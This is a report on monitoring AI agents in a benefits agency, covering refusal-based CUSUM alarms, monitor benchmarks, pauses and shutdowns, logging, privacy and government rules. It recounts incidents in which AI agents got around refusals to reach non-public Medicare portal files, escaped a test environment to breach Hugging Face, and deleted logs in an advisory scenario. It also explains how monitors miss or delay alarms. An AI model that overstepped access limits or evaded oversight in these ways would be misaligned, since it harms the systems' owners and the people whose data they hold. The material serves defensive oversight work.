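CUSUM's guarantees assume that steps are independent, that the agency knows both rates, and that the log is one continuous stream. An agent's log can violate all three assumptions.

Refusals tend to come in clusters because an agent often retries a failed request. If steps were independent, four refusals in a row would occur at about one position in six million in the log. If each refusal had a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, this would happen at about one position in 400 (0.02 × 0.5³), and false alarms would be far more common than the guarantee allows. The agency could count repeated attempts at the same request as one refusal, although persistence is also a sign worth recording.

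The rate after the change is usually unknown. If refusals rose only to 10 per cent, the average delay would be more than 100 steps. At rates below about 8 per cent, S would tend to fall, and an alarm would depend on a chance run of refusals. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) analyses a version of the test that estimates the new rate from recent data. The assumed normal rate may also be wrong. If complicated letters normally lead to refusals in 10 per cent of steps, the test will raise a false alarm about every 100 steps.

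The agency's log consists of 20,000 sessions, many of them running at once. If the refusal rate in one of 99 concurrent sessions rose from 2 to 20 per cent, the combined rate would rise only to about 2.2 per cent, and a single test on the combined log would miss it. Each session therefore needs its own S. But running n tests side by side lowers the guaranteed average time to the first false alarm from e^h to e^h / (n + 1), according to a proof in *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025). With 99 sessions and the lower threshold, the guaranteed average is 100 steps of each session.

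Short sessions can end before an alarm is raised. If the trouble starts at step 30 of 50, only 20 steps remain, so with an average delay of 31 steps, many incidents will end without an alarm. Keeping a second total for each agent across sessions would help with persistent faults, but not with a single hijacked letter.

### How soon published monitors react

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this theory to language models that start to make things up partway through a text. Of the 2,700 test texts, 943 contained at least one hallucination. In theory, a perfect detector using the available measurements could react within about 1.3 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per token. The best real detectors took 11 to 13 tokens.

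Even that figure covers only the detected hallucinations, fewer than a third of the total. When Itkin included the missed ones, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. An agency asking about detection delay should therefore ask how the supplier counts missed incidents in the average. Most of the gap between theory and practice came from the quality of the scores, because the learned score captured less than a quarter of the information in the measurements. Recalibrating the score would not recover the rest.

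*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured when monitors raise alarms on the records of coding agents. Language models wrote pairs of trajectories for the same task, one clean and one in which the agent goes "rogue" at a known step, for example by sending secrets to an outside address. The main measure is the share of detected rogue trajectories in which the first alarm comes within three steps of the rogue step. The test used 108 pairs, and each monitor saw one step at a time.

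| Monitor | Rogue trajectories detected | Detected ones with a timely alarm | Clean trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini as reviewer | 95% | 89% | 6% |
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 23% | 78% |
| 23 types of constraint | 24% | 8% | 25% |

The text patterns detected most rogue trajectories, but on average they raised the alarm five steps too early, on harmless commands. Choosing a step at random would have given a timely alarm in 24 per cent of cases. Halting the agent at every alarm would still prevent the later violations, but it would also halt most clean sessions. The reviewer did far better, giving a timely alarm in about 85 per cent of all rogue cases. Its weakest categories were gaining extra permissions and moving data out, which are probably the two that matter most to a benefits agency.

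These trajectories average 12.7 steps, so a CUSUM that needs 31 steps would usually be too slow for them. Felicia and colleagues acknowledge that they are also cleaner than real logs. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of the benefits agency's sessions, the same rate as in the test, it would interrupt about 1,120 harmless sessions a day.

### Stakes, reversibility and the agent's powers

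Applying the slowest and most expensive checks to every action would waste money and delay claimants. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) offers a way to decide where to use them. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a person. In its framework, how robust the detection should be depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, whether they are reversible, and what the agent's design enables it to do (its "affordances").

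By this standard, the stakes are high for the benefits agency's agent because it reads sensitive personal and financial data. Partnership on AI classes sending messages, starting financial transactions, and deleting or overwriting data as irreversible, but an agency might reasonably treat an overwritten address as reversible if it keeps the old one. An agent with a fixed set of tools and no memory between sessions has limited affordances, and so fewer ways to fail than one that picks and combines tools freely. The agency should review its monitoring when any of the three factors changes. While the agent only drafts replies, a review after each session may be enough, but once it sends letters itself, the agency needs a check before each one goes out.

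Srikumar, who also worked on the Partnership on AI report, and Nguyen likewise advise concentrating monitoring where the risk is highest. They argue that companies now tend to choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets. They also cite the network security practice of logging only a sample, such as one data packet in 1,000. Sampling is good for estimating how common a fault is, but it would miss almost every one-off incident, so the agency should not use it for actions it cannot undo.

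### A graded response

An alarm can trigger anything from an extra log entry to a shutdown of the whole service. The choice depends on how strong the evidence is and whether the agency could undo the agent's next action.

| Response | Evidence | Next action | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the event | One refused request or a slightly raised score | Easy to undo | Almost none |
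| Ask an officer while the agent continues | Several weak signs | Easy to undo, such as saving a draft | About ten minutes of her time |
| Remove a permission | Repeated misuse of one tool | Hard to undo, but only through that tool | Officers do that part of the work |
| Pause the agent | A CUSUM alarm, or a high score just before a consequential action | Hard or impossible to undo | One or more letters wait |
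| Shut the agent down and restore the last safe state | Action after a stop command, interference with monitoring, or a confirmed breach | Possibly harmful and impossible to undo | All letters wait |

Two sessions with the same anomaly score can need different responses, depending on what the agent is about to do. An officer can review the session later if the agent is about to save a draft, but a pause is justified on weaker evidence if it is about to send a payment, because nobody may be able to recover the money.

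The response to an alarm should also be as narrow as the evidence allows. Pausing one session delays one letter, while pausing the whole service for ten minutes delays more than 400. A fault in one session rarely justifies pausing the others unless they probably share its cause, such as a new version of the model.

Blocking a single action is milder than any kind of pause. In Anthropic's system, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block, so a false positive usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands control to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available. For the benefits agency, the safer way should normally be to pass the letter to an officer.

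The software that carries out tool calls has to enforce a pause, because the model may not follow an instruction to stop. An immediate halt could leave a claimant without any payment if the agent has closed the old payment record but not yet opened the new one, so linked changes should go through together or not at all. A shutdown should disable the agent's account in every system it can reach and stop any jobs it has queued. Staff can then restore the database from a copy made before the incident, taking care to keep legitimate changes made since. They can't recall a letter or undo the disclosure of an address, so they also need a list of the people affected.

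### Whether a person can judge in time

The three-step window in StepShield lasts about 13 seconds at the agent's pace. An automatic control can act in that time, but an officer who needs ten minutes to examine an alarm would finish more than six minutes after the whole session had ended. Before any action that the agency can't undo, the software should therefore pause the agent and request an officer's review.

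OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user. The user can resume the work if the alarm was false. Because the user knows the task but also wants it finished, a benefits agency could instead let an officer with no backlog of her own decide whether to resume.

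A pause gives the officer time but doesn't ensure that she pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked them to approve its commands. One request in each session was clearly dangerous, and 13.6 per cent of the testers blocked it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so officers responsible for real claims may do better, though they will also be prone to alarm fatigue.

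The way an approval request is presented may affect how often people reject it. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3 per cent of its requests for individual permissions, though this may be because plans contain more to disagree with. The agency could still show officers the letter, the agent's next action and the reason for the alarm together, and ask whether the action fits the letter. If nobody answers, the session should stay paused, so that an alarm late on a Friday afternoon does not result in approval by default.

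### False stops and the manual fallback

A false stop harms the claimant most. She may go the weekend without money if an alarm on that Friday holds back her letter. The agency can reduce this harm by having an officer answer the letter by hand while a colleague works out why the agent behaved oddly. Each type of letter should have a maximum waiting time, perhaps an hour for an eviction and two days for a change of address, after which it goes to an officer even if the alarm is unresolved.

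This requires a manual fallback, a way to provide the service without the agent. Suppose the agency shuts the agent down for a day and has 40 officers available to answer letters. At ten minutes per letter and eight hours per officer, they can answer 1,920 of the day's 20,000 letters. They could answer all 200 letters that mention an eviction in about 33 hours of combined work, less than one hour per officer, but only if they can find those letters without the agent. If the agent can handle 2,000 letters a day above normal demand after it restarts, it will take about nine days to clear the remaining 18,080.

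If the fallback is weak, a manager who knows that a shutdown means a nine-day backlog will want very strong evidence before ordering one, and may wait too long after an alarm. The agency therefore needs enough trained staff, direct access to the records and a separate way to sort urgent letters. It should also practise working without the agent, for instance by switching it off for a morning every few months, so that officers can find problems such as a missing password or an outdated form before a real incident.

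## The Medicare statistics portal incident

An agency can pause an agent, or fall back on its officers, only if it knows the agent is there. In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally reached non-public files on a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the site, did not notice, and its staff found out only when they opened an email from OpenAI twelve weeks later.

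### Refusals, other routes and an unread email

The agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI used the underlying model for training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

The agent first tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregated figures. Its requests were refused there too, but it found a way around the refusals and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the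 agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His remark describes the agent's behaviour but does not establish a motive.

The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. They come from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released in November and Information Age summarised. Some accounts say the agent got in on 18 June because it was still that date in the United States.

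| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent reaches non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a retrospective review | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff begin to check whether the weakness is real | 87 |
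| 15 September, 6 p.m. | The agency, having confirmed the weakness, takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI's internal detection therefore took up to 54 days, about three-fifths of the time before the portal went offline. Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned to notify people even with partial information.

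The agency accounted for the remaining five and a half days. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, although staff were supposed to check the mailbox daily. They began assessing it on a Friday afternoon and started validating the weakness on Monday. On Tuesday, specialists who test systems by attacking them helped confirm it, and executives discussed the effect of taking the portal offline before agreeing to do so.

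By then the agent had long since finished. An alarm could have helped stop it only if it had come within minutes, at an hour when few officials were at their desks. A slower alarm would still have been useful, because anyone else who found the weakness could have used it until 15 September.

Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. The agent went beyond its authorised limits, but there is no sign that OpenAI tried to stop it and failed, so the case does not clearly meet the Institute for Security and Technology's definition. It would probably meet Ying and colleagues' definition, because Services Australia said the agent wrote files to an internal server. The case is better evidence about detection than about whether a developer can halt an agent.

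### The harm known and not found

OpenAI says the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Its review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in. A briefing to the responsible minister on 18 September described the incident as "low impact". In November, Albanese still called it minor in terms of personal privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

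This is plausible because the portal exists to publish totals. But a finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the logs it is based on, and the first assessment came from the company whose agent caused the incident. On 18 September, Services Australia's security staff were still searching their own logs to check that the agent's activity had gone no further than OpenAI's email described. The government has not published the detailed results.

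OpenAI's records also can't show whether anyone else used the same weakness before the portal went offline. Only the agency's records could show that.

### Two sets of logs

OpenAI had the agent's trajectory, and Services Australia had its own server records of the same events. Neither set is public, so most of the table below is inferred from what such logs usually contain. But OpenAI's records must have held enough to reconstruct the incident, because the company did so weeks afterwards, and Services Australia must have kept at least some logs, because its staff searched them.

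| Evidence | OpenAI's trajectory | Services Australia's server records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's task | Yes | No |
| The failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare | Yes | No, because the Institute has its own logs |
| Refusals at the portal | Yes | Probably, as requests that ended in an error |
| Files written to the server | Yes, as the agent's actions | Probably, as new files with a date |
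| That the visitor was an AI agent | Yes | Only if the visitor identified itself or its network address gave it away |
| Other people's use of the same weakness | No | Possibly |

OpenAI was much better placed than the website's operator to recognise the problem. Its record of the agent's trajectory would have linked an innocent question about skin medicines to a refusal at one agency and unauthorised access at another. A reviewer that compared the task with the actions would have had good reason to raise an alarm. The server's logs would have shown only a series of requests from an unfamiliar address in the early morning, and public websites receive many such requests from search engines, students' scripts and people in other time zones.

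Each government agency also had only part of the sequence. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in September that the agent's contact with the Institute and two state bodies seemed "entirely normal", with only public information accessed. His statement is compatible with the later account of a failed attempt to access non-public data, since a refused request exposes no data. The refusal was an early sign of trouble, but a website's owner has little reason to investigate a request that its defences have already stopped. A joint search of several agencies' logs might have connected the refused request to the agent's other activity, if the agent used the same network address for both.

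Even if Services Australia had scored every trajectory of every agent it ran, those scores would not have revealed the outside agent on 19 June. Australia's standard for agents in government would not have helped either, insofar as it applies to the agents that agencies themselves use. To detect other people's agents, an agency has to rely on the access logs of the systems that outsiders can reach.

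At the October hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, Information Age reported. He also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites against agents. The advice is sound, although it also suits OpenAI. OpenAI eventually searched its records and emailed the agency, but someone who had deliberately directed an agent at the portal would not have done so, and the agency would have had only its own server records to detect the breach.

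Agencies also have to keep those records long enough. An agency that deleted its server logs after 60 days would have had none from 19 June when the email arrived on day 83.

### A rule on repeated refusals

An alarm on repeated refusals is an obvious candidate, since Albanese spoke of several blocks that the agent worked around. The published accounts do not give the number of refusals, so we cannot tell whether the alarm would have gone off. The CUSUM test on refusals in the last section, with its lower threshold, needed four in a row. If the agent met four in quick succession at the portal, such a rule on the server's log would have raised an alarm. If it met two at the Institute and two at the portal, neither agency's rule would have raised one, but a rule on OpenAI's record of the agent's trajectory could have, as long as the agent took few other steps in between.

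The rule's false alarm rate is just as uncertain, because no one has published refusal rates for harmless visits to the portal. Suppose a portal has 5,000 visits a day with 20 requests each, it refuses 1 per cent of requests at random, and the rule raises an alarm at five refusals in one visit. The probability of five or more refusals in a visit is about 1.4 in a million, so the agency would get a false alarm roughly once every five months.

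Now suppose that one visit in 200 comes from a program with an outdated password or a dead link, and that the program retries until it has failed ten times. The refusal rate rises only from 1 to about 1.25 per cent, but the rule now produces 25 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take staff about four hours a day. With one real incident a year, about one alarm in 9,000 would be real. The average refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the rule will fire. An agency has to count how many harmless visits contain runs of refusals, which it can do by applying the rule to a few months of old logs.

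The rule is even harder to use on the developer's side. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of agent runs. If one harmless run in 1,000 triggered the rule, every billion runs would produce a million false alarms. The true share could well be higher, because agents researching questions online constantly meet paywalls, login pages and broken links. OpenAI would need a second check, such as a language-model reviewer, to separate agents that gave up or found a public source from those that tried to force their way in.

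A narrower rule would probably have worked better at the portal. Visitors to a statistics site only need to read it, so new files on its server should come from staff or scheduled updates. An alarm for any new file that didn't match a planned update could have caught the files the agent wrote, regardless of how many refusals came first. Most false alarms would come from updates that staff forgot to record.

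The agency could have derived this rule beforehand from the portal's purpose, without knowing anything about AI agents. Picking the right rule is easy in hindsight, though, and an agent that only read files would not have triggered this one. It is not publicly known whether the portal had any such check. The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected data site.

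### Searching 50 petabytes afterwards

OpenAI continued to search its records after the Medicare incident became public on 24 September. The review covers about 50 petabytes and costs more than US$500,000 a day. Information Age reports that OpenAI's own models do part of the work on about 7,000 dedicated graphics processors. By the October hearing, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

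One of these was the government of New South Wales. On 29 September, OpenAI found that its agents had accessed a state website without authorisation in June and obtained historical non-public data on bushfires. It informed the state after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), again citing the Guardian. OpenAI took at least 91 days to detect the access, longer than in the Medicare case, but notified the government much faster than the 29 days it took there.

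OpenAI had found the Medicare access by 12 August but took another seven weeks to find the New South Wales access, which dates from the same month. The Guardian attributes the gap to the volume of data. It is unclear whether the earlier search had not yet reached the relevant records or had checked them and missed the access. The second would be more worrying, because it would suggest that the search was not sensitive enough. Either way, the number of incidents found so far is a minimum.

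Anthropic told the October hearing that it had searched for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the search was to detect such cases, and the published report of the hearing does not include the search's miss rate.

Retrospective review is a poor substitute for monitoring during a run, but it lets investigators use what they learned from one incident to search old records for others. They can also take hours to examine a trajectory that a live check must judge in seconds. This works only if the developer has kept complete trajectories, including those of runs that seemed unremarkable at the time.

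### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, according to HCAMag's *OpenAI discloses more victims in rogue agent cyber incident*, and said its own AI had played an integral part in detecting it, as Scientific American reported. OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role the following week. People familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI had noticed nothing until well after the threat was contained, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

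OpenAI had an earlier warning on 27 June, eight days after the Medicare access, when a security monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The alarm came in time, but staff misjudged how serious the activity was. In the Medicare case, by contrast, there is no public evidence of any alarm before the retrospective review.

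OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. When it replayed the Hugging Face records through the new system, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI already knew about this incident, so the replay doesn't show how the system would perform on an unfamiliar one.

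OpenAI began its extensive review of agent activity after the Hugging Face attack, and that review uncovered the access to the Medicare portal. Services Australia was therefore warned partly because of another organisation's detector.

### The rapid review

When Albanese announced the incident, he said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Why the systems missed it is the most useful question for agencies that want to learn from the case, and the public still has no official answer.

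The government commissioned a rapid review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Under its *Terms of Reference*, the review was to assess whether laws, governance and information-sharing were adequate for a cyber incident involving AI. They list five subjects for recommendations, including reporting requirements, the obligations of AI companies and ways to strengthen government networks. They do not specifically mention the missed detection, although the work on networks could have covered it. On 10 November, the government accepted and published all 18 recommendations but withheld the report and its findings. It is therefore unclear whether the server's logs contained clear signs of the access, or whether an alarm went off and nobody acted on it.

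Several of the review's recommendations are relevant to detection. It recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. It also recommends exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, which might reveal attempts like the one at the Institute of Health and Welfare. Finally, it proposes stronger baseline defences and fewer government systems reachable from the internet, which would leave agencies with fewer access logs to monitor.

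A reporting duty would have shortened only part of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to notify the government within three days of recording the incident, the notice would have arrived by 15 August, 57 days after the access instead of 83. The duty would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet found the incident.

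## What governments require of agencies that run AI agents

Governments have published rules for agencies that run their own AI agents, but few of these rules have legal force. The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on logs and monitoring, but they will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Australia tells its agencies what they "must" do, but in a document labelled best-practice guidance. Canada, Singapore, the UK and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership have published non-binding advice.

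### Binding rules and advice

Criterion AGT.8.1 of the Australian Government's agentic AI addendum requires agencies to continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. It lists what this "may include", such as watching for goal drift, checking that an agent stays within its permitted scope, and examining the error messages from failed tool calls, but it does not require any of these. An agency that only set alerts for high computing use could therefore argue that it was monitoring its agents.

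Under criterion AGT.8.2, agencies "should" establish a control tower, a central layer that shows which agents are running, what they cost, and whether they are secure and comply with regulations. It may also analyse data in real time and automate some responses to incidents. An agency can therefore operate without a control tower, but it "must" still have monitoring. Neither criterion names a penalty, and the Australian Government's introduction presents the addendum as guidance, so "must" is probably an instruction within government that gives claimants no enforceable right.

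The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, comes closest to describing an anomaly detector. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends monitoring agents with rules or "behavioural baselines" that trigger alerts or pauses, and flagging differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does. But it also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The benefits agency's agent reads medical evidence, so using it would go against this advice however good the detector was.

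Canada's guide tells federal employees to monitor an agent's security and accuracy and set up alerts for unexpected behaviour. They must also check whether a separate directive on automated decisions applies. For the ticket-closing agent described earlier, the government's remedy is a fixed rule that needs no baseline. If the agent tries to close a ticket, it pauses automatically and alerts staff.

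Singapore's Cyber Security Agency released its addendum on securing agentic AI on 17 June 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes it as the final version after a consultation in 2025 and notes that its measures are voluntary. Another Singaporean authority launched a broader governance framework in January, which is also non-binding, according to Inside Privacy.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agent security on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Organisations should be able to analyse an agent's actions in near real time and afterwards, using its transcripts, access logs and network traffic, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC also encourages organisations to make their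 agents easy for others to identify, for example by using network addresses that anyone can trace to their owner. If OpenAI's agent had used such an address, Services Australia's server logs could have shown whose agent it was.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and allow the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to monitor the system in line with the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to competent people. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities "without undue delay".

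These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that helps decide who receives a benefit would probably count as high-risk, but one that only sorts letters might not.

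The texts also differ on how to keep logs and stop an agent:

| Text | Force | Logs | Stopping an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's addendum | "Must" and "should", in best-practice guidance | Capture what record-keeping rules require, including prompts that agents write | Let people intervene in high-risk or irreversible actions |
| Five Eyes guidance | Advice | Give agents no write access; have a person approve any deletion | Allow interruption during a task |
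| Canada's guide | Guidance | Record every action in a system the agent cannot change | Keep a "kill switch" outside the agent |
| NCSC's interim advice | Advice | Protect logs and make them unalterable where possible | Halt the agent at once, and cut its network access and its link to the model |
| EU AI Act | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Suspend use if the system may present a risk |

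### No target for misses, false alarms or delay

Australia's monitoring criteria, the Five Eyes guidance, Canada's guide and Article 26 set no maximum for missed incidents, false alarms or detection delay. Turner's account of the NCSC's advice mentions no such limits, and Singapore's measures are voluntary, so they could not impose any. A detector could satisfy Australia's duty to monitor continuously whether it finds 38 per cent of incidents or 95 per cent.

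Canada comes closest to asking agencies for measurements. Its guide suggests time to pause, time to fix and the number of affected cases as evidence that an agency's controls work, but it sets no targets. In the EU, a deployer must report a risk without undue delay, but only once it has reason to suspect one. An agency with a poor detector could therefore have to report fewer risks, and report them later.

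Governments would find it hard to set a single figure for all agencies. An agency could meet any sensitivity requirement by flagging every session, and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent means 200 alarms a day at the benefits agency but only two at an office that handles 200 letters a day.

Governments would do better to require each agency to measure its detector's performance and give the results to an auditor. The agency might report that the detector found 57 of 60 staged incidents, took six steps on average to raise a true alarm, and raised 20 false alarms a day. It might also report that staff could stop the agent within 40 seconds. The auditor could calculate from the first result that the detector would probably find between 86 and 98 per cent of similar incidents.

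### Detailed logs and citizens' privacy

A detector works better with detailed records that go back a long way. At the benefits agency, these records would include letters about illness, debt and divorce from people who had little choice but to write. The Five Eyes guidance calls for operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory and internal reasoning. But the Australian Government warns that agentic systems may retain too much data and so increase the risk of privacy breaches. Canada wants agencies to log the raw values in a tool call only when they have a specific need for them.

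The agency can avoid much of this conflict by replacing the claimant numbers in the detector's data with codes. Software calculates each code from the claimant number and a secret key, and the same number always produces the same code. An analyst could then see whether forty lookups concerned one person or forty, and whether the agent opened the letter writer's record or somebody else's, without learning who these people were.

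The key used to turn claimant numbers into codes has to stay secret. Claimant numbers have only five digits, so without a key, anyone who knew the method could calculate the codes for all 100,000 possible numbers almost instantly and match any code to its claimant number. Someone outside the monitoring team should hold the key and use it only when an alarm requires an officer to open the case. The agency should log each use, because a curious employee could misuse the monitoring records just as an agent could misuse the database.

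Replacing personal details with codes doesn't make the logs anonymous, because the time of a session, a rare benefit and the name of a small town may together identify someone. Codes also don't help a language-model reviewer, which has to read the letter and the draft reply to detect that the draft reveals a former partner's address.

Written reasoning is even harder to handle, because the Australian Government wants agencies to document how an agent reasons without exposing personal or sensitive data in its explanations. If the reasoning might expose such data, agencies can use an auditable record of the decision instead. For example, the record might state that the agent opened another claimant's file because the letter mentioned her son's claim. But comparing an agent's intentions with its actions, as the Five Eyes guidance recommends, works better with the original text. The agency could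 run that comparison as soon as the session ends, then store the result with the shorter record and restrict access to the full reasoning.

The records also serve different purposes, so the agency does not need to keep them all for the same length of time. The retention periods below are illustrative.

| Record | Kept for | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, drafts and reasoning, encrypted | Six months | To investigate incidents that come to light late |
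| Tool calls with coded claimant numbers | Two years | To compare one busy season with the next |
| Daily totals for each agent, without codes | As long as the agent is in use | To find slow growth in its access |
| All records of a session under investigation | Until the case closes | Evidence |

Keeping logs for six months would have been enough in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's email arrived on day 83. The EU's rules also set six months as the minimum for automatically generated logs, although data protection law can override this. A baseline that has to cover a full year needs records kept for longer, but it can use the tool calls and daily totals without the letters.

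### Logs that an agent cannot change

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy evidence just by following an instruction. In one of the Five Eyes scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. At the benefits agency, the software that runs the agent's tool calls should write the log under its own account, and the agent's account should have no access to the log.

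The agency can also use hashes to make changes by anyone else detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a record, and changing even one character of the record produces a different hash. If each record includes the hash of the previous one, then after a change to the fourth record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fifth. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so every hour the agency should send the latest one to another body, such as the national audit office. The audit office would receive only the hash and no personal data.

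An unalterable log creates a privacy problem, because nobody can delete a claimant's data from it when the retention period ends. The agency could encrypt each day's records with a separate key and destroy the key after six months. The text would then be unreadable, but the hashes would still match if the software had calculated them from the encrypted version. Before destroying a key, staff would have to copy any session under investigation and encrypt the copy with another key.

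Decommissioning an agent can also destroy evidence. The Australian Government expects agencies that decommission an agent to ensure that its tools, logs and resources are "properly removed or repurposed". An agency that has just shut down a misbehaving agent should save the agent's logs before doing this.

### When three organisations hold the logs

The benefits agency runs its own agent loop, but many agencies will pay an integrator, a company that builds an agent around another company's model and runs it for them. Three organisations would then typically share the evidence and the means of stopping the agent:

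| Organisation | Records it holds | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The model's full input and output, including its reasoning | Access to the model |
| Integrator | The tool-call record and the application log | The agent loop and any queued tasks |
| Agency | Access logs for its own systems and its officers' decisions | The agent's account in those systems |

If an instruction hidden in a letter hijacked the agent, the supplier might have a log of the instruction, and the integrator might have a log of the forty lookups it caused. The agency would know whose records the agent had opened. None of them could reconstruct the whole incident alone.

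The official texts put most of the responsibility on the agency, even though it may hold the least evidence about the agent's behaviour. Australian agencies must make a person accountable for an agent's decisions and should monitor the whole system, including tools run by third parties. In Canada, a named owner is always accountable and needs a delegate during absences, and staff need a way to pause the agent when its ownership is unclear. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the deployer must suspend a risky system and does not have to find out first whose component failed. The agency should disable the agent's account, then tell the integrator and the supplier to preserve their records.

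An agency needs more than a name on an organisational chart to show that its oversight would work. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, argues that the evidence should be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The agency could test all four by staging an alarm on a Friday afternoon.

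The EU's rules do not guarantee that the agency can obtain the other records. Article 19 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, but neither article gives the deployer a right to the provider's logs. The integrator would probably count as the provider. The model supplier sells a general-purpose component and might be neither provider nor deployer, in which case the log-keeping requirements could fail to cover the model's full reasoning.

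The agency therefore has to get access through its contracts. The terms below would give its detector most of what it needs. The figures are again illustrative.

| Contract term | Reason |
|---|---|
| Tool-call records arrive within five seconds and carry a session number that all three organisations use | With hourly deliveries, up to 2,500 sessions could end before the detector received their records |
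| The organisations' clocks agree to within a second | A ten-second error covers about two steps and could make a letter sent after a stop command appear to come before it |
| The agency receives the full reasoning, or its reviewer can run on the supplier's servers | A summary may leave out the sentence that explains an action |
| The supplier gives two weeks' notice of a model change, and every record includes the model version | Staff can prepare a new baseline and tell an update from a fault |
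| Suppliers keep logs as long as the agency does and preserve them on request | Routine deletion could otherwise destroy evidence during an investigation |
| Suppliers report a suspected incident within 24 hours to a contact point that is always staffed | OpenAI's notice to Services Australia came late and then sat unread |
| The agency can cut off the agent without anyone's help | A supplier's support desk may be closed |
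| The agency may plant test incidents | Otherwise, it cannot measure how many incidents the whole arrangement misses |

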